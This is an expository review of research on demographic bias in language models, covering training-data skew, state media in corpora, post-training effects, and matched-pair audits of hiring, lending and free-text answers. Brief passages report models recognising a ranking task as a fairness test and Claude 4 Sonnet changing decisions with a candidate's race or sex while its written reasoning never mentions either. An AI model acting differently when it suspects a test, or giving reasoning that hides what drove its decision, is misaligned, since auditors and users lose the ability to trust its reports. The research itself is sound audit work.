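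Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues made a similar comparison for politics in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025). They sampled the training data of three model families and classified the documents. There were between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although more than 90% of each sample was neither. To measure the data's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. They also asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The correlation between the data's stances and the models' was 0.88.

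Both results fit the idea that models learn skew from text, but neither shows that changing the text would change the model. The political result is especially hard to interpret because the views in the corpora were very similar on the eight issues. A model might therefore match another model's corpus almost as well as its own.

### The ClinicalBERT audit

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports the opposite pattern. ClinicalBERT is a 2019 model trained on notes from a Boston hospital to fill in missing words. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes and inserted descriptions such as "Black female". He compared the probabilities the model gave to words such as "agitated" and "refused" with those it gave when the description was of a white man, then checked whether each difference was in the same direction as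 in the notes.

Of 32 statistically significant gaps, 21 ran in opposite directions in the notes and the model, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. "Refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of its bias itself and that rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to fix it.

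The evidence does not support that conclusion. Patients' race came from the hospital's database, not from the text of the notes. If a note never mentions that a patient is Black, a model cannot learn from it to associate "Black" with "refused", however often "refused" appears. ClinicalBERT also started from BERT, which had already been trained on Wikipedia and books. Some of the associations that contradict the notes may come from that earlier text, which the audit did not count.

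The word counts also seem to be very small. Every published rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000, which fits one, two or three occurrences in about 2,400 words. The rates for Black patients fit a total of about 13,000 words, in which "agitated" would have appeared six times, or 4.6 times per 10,000 words, compared with 4.4 for white patients. The model gave "agitated" a lower probability for both Black men and Black women, so the audit counted two contradictions. If the word had appeared five times instead of six, the rate for Black patients would have been below the rate for white patients, and the audit would have counted two agreements.

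The paper's tables list only 17 of the 32 significant gaps. Soetan reports that all 17 survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for multiple tests, but the largest p-value is 0.05, which could survive only if the correction left out every non-significant test. A table gives a higher rate for "compliance" for Black patients, but the appendix gives a higher rate for white patients. The audit covers one older model and 16 words, and Soetan acknowledges that phrases such as "the Black female patient" may be rare in the notes. The audit shows that a simple word count can be a poor guide to a model's predictions, but it does not show where those predictions came from.

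### Apparent amplification

Soetan calls these reversals "bias amplification", but the term usually means that a model is skewed in the same direction as its data, only more strongly. *How far can bias go?* (2024), a study of gender and occupation in OLMo and its training corpus, reports this kind of amplification. Such findings are puzzling because models are trained to match their data.

An older study of image generation offers one explanation. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the images Stable Diffusion produced for 62 occupations with the captioned images used to train it. They measured amplification as

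|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones showed women, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

Comparing the training images with the generated images was misleading because more than half of the training captions mentioned gender, while the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never did. Captions mentioned gender more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Among training images of engineers with captions that did not mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

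When Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions that mentioned gender, the average amplification fell to 8.66 points. Also choosing captions worded like the prompts reduced it to 4.35 points, and using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.68. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from differences between the wording of the captions and the prompts.

An auditor of a language model can make the same mistake by comparing the model's answers with every mention of a female surgeon in the corpus. A prompt that asks for a story about "a surgeon" is closer to sentences that introduce a surgeon without stating a sex, so the auditor should compare the answers with what follows those sentences.

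### Retraining on different data

Experiments that change the training data and hold everything else fixed provide causal evidence. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size that other researchers had trained on different mixtures of text. On both collections of sentence pairs, removing Reddit from one corpus brought the preference for gender stereotypes closer to 50%, which would mean no preference. The same change moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two collections.

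Mixing corpora had no consistent effect either. On one collection, models trained on only the first or only the second of two corpora preferred the stereotype in 61.0% and 61.9% of pairs, while a model trained on a blend with three-quarters of its text from the second corpus preferred it in 63.5%.

These differences are small compared with those that chance produces. The researchers also tested ten copies of a smaller model, trained on the same data with different random settings. The copies' overall scores on the other collection varied by up to 3.9 percentage points, and their scores on stereotypes about physical appearance by 19.4. One filter raised a model's overall score on that collection by 3.7 points, less than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring copies. Replacing one web corpus with another may do little because most web corpora contain similar stereotypes. None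 of these experiments removed a particular association from a corpus and retrained the model to see whether the association disappeared.

### State media in training data

The clearest evidence that specific text changes a model's answers concerns government-controlled media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages shared with newspaper articles that followed government scripts or with articles from an official Chinese app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking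 those sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus.

Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model whose training data included little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and ordinary web documents. They asked the models 144 questions about Chinese politics. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. Since the copies differed only in the added text, this is causal evidence that official scripts have an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general.

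The size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. Llama 2 was trained on a concentrated set of the articles after its main training, whereas a commercial model's training data mixes them with a vast amount of other text. The researchers could not train a commercial model without state media for comparison, so they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%.

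Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. They have since rerun their audits on newer models and found the same pattern. This part of the evidence is correlational. People in countries with little press freedom could also be praising the government online because they support it or fear punishment, even if they never copy state media.

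The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Some developers already try to remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter for Russian state propaganda, which the developers used because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights. Association counts cannot correct for this censorship because they omit what people were prevented from writing.

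### How later training can hide or reverse a skew

After pretraining, developers train a model further on example answers and on rankings of answers by people or other models. This stage, called post-training, can change what a model writes without removing the associations it learned earlier.

Yahia and colleagues looked for those associations inside three small models. They first disrupted the part of the input that named a group, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original internal state at one point in the model and measured how much of the preference returned. States copied from a model before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as that version's own states did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training therefore left the associations largely intact. It changed their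 strength only modestly, raising the average preference for stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and lowering it by 9% in Llama 3.2.

The text a model writes can change much more. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Another model then inferred the gender from each story. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of post-training as before it, and 3.1 times as high after the last. A 3.1-fold increase in the odds would raise the share of women in an occupation from 50% to about 76%, or from 10% to about 26%.

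The stories overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations. However, the ranking of occupations was still stereotypical, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. An auditor who looked only at the overall share of women would see a skew towards women and miss the stereotypes.

The examples used in the first stage of post-training do not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in that data, and mentions of most of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the original model had to continue a first-person description, while the later versions were told to write a story. This difference cannot explain the further rise between the later versions, which all received the same kind of prompt.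 Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the gender balance of the preference data used in the second stage, so the cause of that rise is still unknown.

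## Testing language models that score or select people

Employers and lenders can ask a language model to rate a résumé, rank a list of applicants or recommend for or against a loan. These uses come closest to the original test because each involves an identifiable person and a favourable outcome. An auditor can therefore calculate an impact ratio on real applicants. An auditor can also submit the same application many times under different names and compare the answers, which is hard to do with a human recruiter.

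### Impact ratios on real applicants

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues first tried the impact ratio in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and they kept the 801 applicants with both a résumé and a video interview. They gave GPT-3.5 the job requirements and each applicant's résumé and interview transcript, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

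The ratings had no set cut-off for passing, so the researchers tried three. When only a 5 counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white ones. When a 4 also counted, white applicants had the highest pass rate, and men and women passed at about the same rate. When a 3 counted too, all groups passed at about the same rate.

The sample was too small to show which groups the model favoured. About 80 of the applicants were Hispanic and 312 were white. If the model's true pass rate were 25% for both groups, the ratio of their pass rates would fall by chance between 0.65 and 1.53 in 95% of samples this size. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not explain a gap. For example, the women who applied may have been better qualified than the men.

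*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general-purpose models with Match Score, a hiring model sold by the researchers' employer, Eightfold. The researchers used about 10,000 pairings of a real candidate with a job and counted a score at or above the model's median as a pass. Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the lowest ratios for the general-purpose models ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. Match Score was also more accurate, scoring a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose model.

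The authors have a commercial interest in this result, and some of the data may favour their product. Candidates counted as successful if they reached an on-site interview or a later stage. If employers saw Match Score's ratings before choosing whom to interview, the accuracy figure partly measures how much the ratings influenced them. The comparison also pools many industries and roles, so a group whose members tended to apply for jobs that suited them would do well under any model.

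The lowest ratio can also be a poor summary of a model's results. GPT-4o's lowest ratio, 0.774, compares the pass rate of Native American candidates (59.3%) with that of Asian candidates (76.6%). The margin of error is ±0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.860 for Black candidates and 0.895 for white candidates, and the pass rates of men and women were closer under GPT-4o than under Match Score (ratios of 0.997 and 0.933).

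Software had removed names and other personal details from every résumé before any model scored it, so names cannot explain the gaps. The gaps may come from real differences in how well candidates fitted the jobs, or from clues to race that survived the redaction. Impact ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How a matched-pair test works

A matched-pair test holds qualifications fixed by design. The method comes from field experiments on employers, often called correspondence experiments. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively white or distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

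Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a later, larger experiment of this kind, with 83,000 applications to 108 American companies. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. Each model read one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

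Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer do not affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black candidate does, and n the total number of pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / n.

For GPT-3.5, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, so the gap was 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than a series of coin flips would produce:

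χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. The standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, compared with about 0.46 if each group had 24,024 unrelated applicants and half of them received callbacks. Because pairs built from the same job posting are not independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% range of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

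When a model gives ratings, the auditor averages the difference in score between versions of the same application and usually reports it as a standardized mean difference. The auditor resamples by original application, since all versions of an application share the same strengths and weaknesses.

### What a name tells the model

The test assumes that a name signals the applicant's group and nothing else. Auditors can check the first part of this assumption by asking the model which group a name suggests. Gaebler and colleagues did this, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended race and sex.

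Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, ran a similar check on résumés that also listed affiliations and sometimes a language. Four models correctly identified at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. For most of the white versions, the models answered that they could not tell. A gap between "Black" and "white" résumés may therefore reflect whether the applicant's race is apparent.

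It is harder to show that a name signals nothing else. Names also suggest education, income and citizenship, so a penalty for a distinctively Black name might partly be a penalty for one that sounds working-class. Field experiments have the same problem. Using many names at least prevents one odd name from determining the result. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 for each combination of race and sex, and Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group.

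The rest of the application must also fit the name. Gaebler and colleagues removed references to husbands and wives. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities, because a historically Black college on the résumé of an applicant with a typically white name would have given conflicting signals about race.

A matched-pair test measures only the effect of the signal it changes. If an employer deletes names before scoring, a test that swaps names will find no gap, but the model may still respond to a dialect or a previous job. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple classifier could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left. An auditor therefore also needs the impact ratio, although that ratio cannot show what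 caused a gap.

### Which applicants the models favour

For their matched-pair test, Gaebler and colleagues wrote eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them. The models rated women above men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white applicants, though the racial gaps were smaller in the two Mistral models. The average gaps were no more than about 0.2 of a standard deviation.

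As with credit scores, such a gap matters more when the cut-off is high. If scores followed a bell curve and 10% of the lower-rated group passed the cut-off, 14% of the higher-rated group would pass, a ratio of 0.72.

Other early tests had different results. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI model scored women higher but Black men lower. These differences were large enough to change a candidate's chance of being hired by one or two percentage points.

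Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. GPT-3.5 was the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. The others showed either no significant gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

| Model | White minus Black callbacks (points) | Male minus female callbacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
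| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The largest gap in favour of women was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model. Gaebler and colleagues had also tested a version of GPT-3.5, which favoured women and minorities. The two teams may have used different versions, or the model may behave differently when it gives a rating than when it answers yes or no. Results from one model are weak evidence of how all models behaved in 2023.

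*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found even smaller gaps in GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The researchers used 12 profiles each for hiring, consumer credit and emergency medicine, and paired every profile with 40 names. They tested whether models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise them when ranking them side by side, as an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the gap in the earlier study. Shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

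Ranking identical résumés was uninformative. The models ranked four candidates as equal every time when they differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker profiles, and rotated the names so that each race had each profile equally often. In these lists, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or sex.

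A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty for Black job applicants larger than about 0.05 places. For lending and medicine, they could not rule out penalties of the size reported in the aid study. Twelve profiles per field is also a small sample, even if a model reads each one many times.

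Noise can also look like bias when an audit covers many groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of the 12 profiles, warns about comparing the spread across several groups with the gap between two. If eight groups have the same true average and equally noisy results, the gap between the highest and lowest will typically be about two and a half times the gap between two groups picked at random.

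### Callbacks and salaries

A model can favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues filled in each of 2,484 anonymised résumés in 12 different ways and asked five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The male versions also contained terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female versions contained terms such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the effect of this wording from that of stated gender, the researchers gave 300 résumés identical wording and changed only the name, title and pronouns, then kept those fixed and changed only the wording. They tested four models in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the salary in all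 eight cases. The male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

The wording effect may matter in practice if men and women describe themselves differently, but a model that assigns a higher salary to a "technical lead" than to a "people manager" is not necessarily responding to sex. The salary gap from the full résumés is not directly comparable with gaps from tests that changed only names.

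### Overcorrection

In the 2025 version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler and colleagues hypothesize that the preference for women and minorities results from developers' attempts to remove bias during post-training. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the same research, calls the pattern a possible overcorrection.

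The direction of the gaps fits this explanation, since human employers in field experiments tend to favour white applicants. Gao and colleagues add that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which would be expected if the same training had shifted both. OLMo 3's stories about workers also featured more women after post-training than before.

None of these hiring studies tested one model before and after post-training, so the cause is unproven. GPT-3.5 had also gone through post-training and still favoured white men in Gao and colleagues' test, so the explanation must depend on how developers trained the later models. Gao and colleagues think developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality, but their evidence for the later move comes mainly from GPT-5.4 mini.

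A preference for women or minorities is unequal treatment, whatever its cause. Title VII also protects white and male applicants, and an employer that rejects a man because of his sex cannot defend itself by pointing to other employers that reject women.

### Prompts and realistic context

Gaebler and colleagues found similar gaps when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told GPT-3.5 to follow federal guidance on discrimination. They also replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia to check whether the model was matching teachers to pupils by race, and the pattern remained.

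Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that results changed when prompts became more realistic. With simple prompts that contained a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no gap between Black and white candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were Meta's, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11.

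Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page, a possible cause, made little difference.

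The models' written reasoning did not reveal the gap. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model never mentioned either as a reason. An employer who reviewed these explanations one at a time would have found nothing wrong, because the problem shows up only in comparisons between versions of the same résumé.

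The researchers also tested a way to remove the gap by changing a model's internal representations of text. Like word embeddings, these representations are lists of numbers, and their averages for Black and white candidates differ in a consistent direction. They found that direction using a separate set of invented examples, then shifted every representation along it to the midpoint between the two averages. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1.

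In the test of colleges, models had favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, so the preference could have had another cause. But shifting the models' representations along the directions for race and sex greatly reduced it, so the models were probably inferring race from the college. Employers can use this method only with access to the model's internals, which sellers of commercial models rarely provide.

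Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap, but they used short prompts without details about a company, so their result does not show that newer models would pass Karvonen and Marks's test. Employers should test a model with the prompt, job description and selection rate they use. Even Karvonen and Marks usually left out a detailed job description.

### Matched pairs in credit

Tests of lending have also produced mixed results. In an early audit, Donald Bowen and colleagues varied the race and credit score stated in mortgage applications based on real records. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in credit approvals when they changed only names.

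Real applications seldom state an applicant's race beside the financial details, and a lender might not show the model a name. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses names to signal race in 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) instead changed the neighbourhood. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and wrote a second version of each, set in a mostly white area with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. They kept the applicant's income, debts and requested loan the same.

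Three of the four small open models denied the applications from minority areas more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the white-area versions. Its approval rates were therefore 45.3% and 66.0%, a ratio of 0.69.

Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in denials but gave different reasons for them. Among the New York applications from Hispanic areas that it denied in both the original and white-area versions, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the white-area versions. American lenders must give specific reasons when they deny credit, and "Other" gives an applicant little to act on. An auditor who compared only approval rates would have missed this difference.

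Instructions against bias had inconsistent effects. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but prompting it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5 7B, a general instruction to obey fair-lending law raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8.

These gaps may be larger than a lender would see. The prompts stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population but left out credit scores, which public mortgage data do not include, so the models had little other information to use. Real lenders had denied every application in the sample, so the results describe weak or borderline cases. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that differed from the one the models were trained on, which could have made the instructions against bias less effective. They did not test the large commercial models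 that lenders are more likely to use.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring test and the widest gap against minority neighbourhoods in this test. The tests differ in both task and demographic signal, so it is unclear which caused the change. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states the more general problem in its title. Passing one test is poor evidence that a model will treat the same groups equally in another.

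### From scores to selections

Many of these audits compare average scores, which may not show who gets selected. Suppose three candidates in group A score 9, 5 and 4, and three in group B score 6, 6 and 6. Both groups average 6, so the score gap is zero, but selecting the top four candidates would take one from group A and three from group B.

| Places | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
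| 1 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

If only one place is available, it goes to group A, but if four are available, three go to group B. An audit based on average scores would show no skew in either case.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, propose a measure based on order, the rank-biserial correlation. The auditor compares every member of group A with every member of group B and calculates

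rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs A wins − share of pairs B wins.

The example has nine pairs. The candidate with 9 beats all three members of group B, and the candidates with 5 and 4 lose to all three. Group A therefore wins three pairs and loses six, so the correlation is 3/9 − 6/9, or −1/3. A correlation of zero would mean that neither group tends to rank higher.

Cyberey and colleagues tested how well this measure and several others predicted selections by ten open models. For the résumé task, they used four jobs and built pools of eight candidates, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They scored each candidate by the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the person was a good fit, then selected the highest scorers. They repeated this over 1,800 rounds and compared each group's selection rate with that of white men.

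The average score gap had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in selection rates, and −0.02 when the researchers counted only qualified candidates. For the rank-biserial measure, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.88 respectively. Increasing the number of places from one to five never raised the score gap's correlation with the selection gap above 0.19.

The second task was to grade essays by native and non-native speakers of English. The score gap did much better than on the first task. Its correlation with the gap in selection rates was 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the rank-biserial measure. Cyberey and colleagues think it did better because the essay grades were fairly evenly spread, while the résumé scores were lopsided and had extreme outliers. One very low score can pull down a group's average without changing who is near the top.

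The rank-biserial measure has an advantage in this experiment because both the measure and the selections depend only on the order of the scores. The résumés were synthetic, and most of the models were small even for 2024, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere. But the weakness of average scores comes from arithmetic, so it does not depend on the model.

The rank-biserial correlation can also mislead, because it summarises the whole ranking, whereas a selective employer uses only the top. In the example it is −1/3 however many places there are, which suggests a disadvantage for group A even when group A takes the only place. An auditor who knows the number of places should count how many each group would get, and use the rank-biserial correlation when that number is unknown.

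## Testing free-form answers

When a chatbot writes a reference letter or explains an immigration policy, the text contains no rating or selection decision to compare across groups, so the auditor has to derive an outcome from it. The usual procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the group signal, as in matched-pair tests of résumés. The auditor collects many answers to each prompt, converts each answer into a number or a label, and compares the two sets.

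### Prompts and samples

The group signal can go in different parts of the prompt, and its position determines what a gap means.

| Whose group changes | Example | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The person described | A reference letter for Emily or for James | The model portrays the groups differently |
| The user | The same question from an Emily or a James | The groups get different help |
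| The intended reader | A leaflet for young men or for older women | The model tailors text by stereotype |
| The side of an argument | An essay for or against gun control | The model helps one side more |

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different letter each time and one letter per prompt says little. Collecting more letters helps, but only up to a point. Suppose a scorer rates letters from 0 to 1. The true gap between letters for men and women varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.10, and letters written from the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. With m prompts and k letters per group for each, the standard error of the average gap is

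√( 0.10²/m + 2 × 0.20²/(m × k) ).

Fifty prompts with 20 letters per group for each prompt give a standard error of 0.017. Collecting ten times as many letters from the same prompts only lowers it to 0.014. Spreading the original 1,000 letters per group over 500 prompts lowers it to 0.010, and the only extra work is writing the prompts.

### Word lists, classifiers and judge models

The simplest way to score answers is to count words from lists for categories such as leadership or warmth. Anyone can repeat the count, but like word counts in a corpus, it misses negation and irony. It also reflects the biases of whoever chose the words. For example, someone who puts "driven" under strength and "supportive" under a softer category has ranked the two words before any letter is written.

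A classifier trained to recognise a quality such as positive sentiment or formality can use context, but it reproduces the judgements of whoever labelled its training examples, and it may react to a group's name as well as to what the text says about the group. Suppose 80% of the letters about each of two groups are favourable, and the classifier's only errors are mislabelling 5% of the favourable letters about the first group and 15% of those about the second. The auditor would report favourable rates of 76% and 68%, a ratio of 0.89, although the true rates are equal.

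Auditors now often use a judge model, a large language model with written instructions for grading. It can assess things that the other scorers can't, such as whether two essays offer equally strong evidence. Its grades depend on how the auditor words the instructions, and it may share the biases of the model it is grading. For example, if both models associate nursing with women, the judge will not flag a story in which every nurse is a woman.

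An auditor can test any of these scorers by swapping the names and pronouns in finished letters and scoring them again. Since the rest of the text is the same, any change in score comes from the scorer. The change isn't always an error, because "articulate" can be ordinary praise for one candidate and condescending for another, and a scorer that never responded to the name would miss the difference.

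### Turning scores into pass rates

To get an impact ratio from scored text, the auditor has to pick a cut-off and count every score above it as favourable. In one hypothetical set of letters, the men's scores average 0.51 and the women's 0.49, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a second set, 80% of the men's letters score 0.9, 80% of the women's score 0.6, and the rest all score 0.4.

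| Letters | Average, men | Average, women | Cut-off | Men favourable | Women favourable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.45 |
| First set | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Second set | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Second set | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the first set fails the four-fifths rule badly because of a difference that few readers would notice, while the second set passes despite a large one. An employer's cut-off determines who gets an interview, but the auditor's isn't used to decide anything, so there is no correct value for it.

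Measures without a cut-off can also be misleading for the first set. The standardized mean difference is 1.0, which is very large by the usual convention, because the scores barely vary. The rank-biserial correlation is also high, at about 0.52. An auditor should therefore report the gap in the scorer's own units, show both distributions, and read some letters from each group to judge whether a difference of 0.02 matters.

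### Names as probes

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) is the largest audit to use name swaps. It has models choose from fixed labels, so it tests name swaps without the difficulty of scoring free text. The audit used the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories, with four tasks for each kind of name. Sixteen open models labelled sentences containing these names in English, Russian and Chinese, under four styles of prompt, which produced 1.9 billion data points. These come from about 12,000 sentences, reused with different names, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

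GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences so that the text alone determines the label. If a country's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", the correct label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. If the model's answer changes with the country's name, the answer reflects something the sentence doesn't contain.

To score a name, the researchers give each label a weight, multiply it by the probability the model assigns to that label, and add up the results. They then compare the total with the average for all names in the same sentence:

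normalised score = (score for this name − average score) / standard deviation across names.

Suppose the weights are +1 for "credible" and −1 for "not credible", and the model gives "not credible" a probability of 90% for the average country and 88% for Sweden. The scores are −0.80 and −0.76. If the standard deviation is 0.02, Sweden's standardised score is +2. It would also be +2 if the probabilities were 99.9% and 99.8% and the standard deviation were 0.001. In both cases the model would choose "not credible" for Sweden, which is the right label. The standardised scores therefore show which names a model rates more favourably, but not how often a name changes the model's answer.

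Results from invented sentences might not hold for real ones, so Elbouanani and colleagues also took news sentences, tweets, financial texts and fact-checked statements, and blanked out the names. They scored each name on this natural text and on synthetic text for the same task. In Llama 3 70B, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. In the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, the correlation fell to 0.74 on the English fact-checking statements. The two kinds of text were not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 had also rewritten natural sentences that gave away details such as gender or location.

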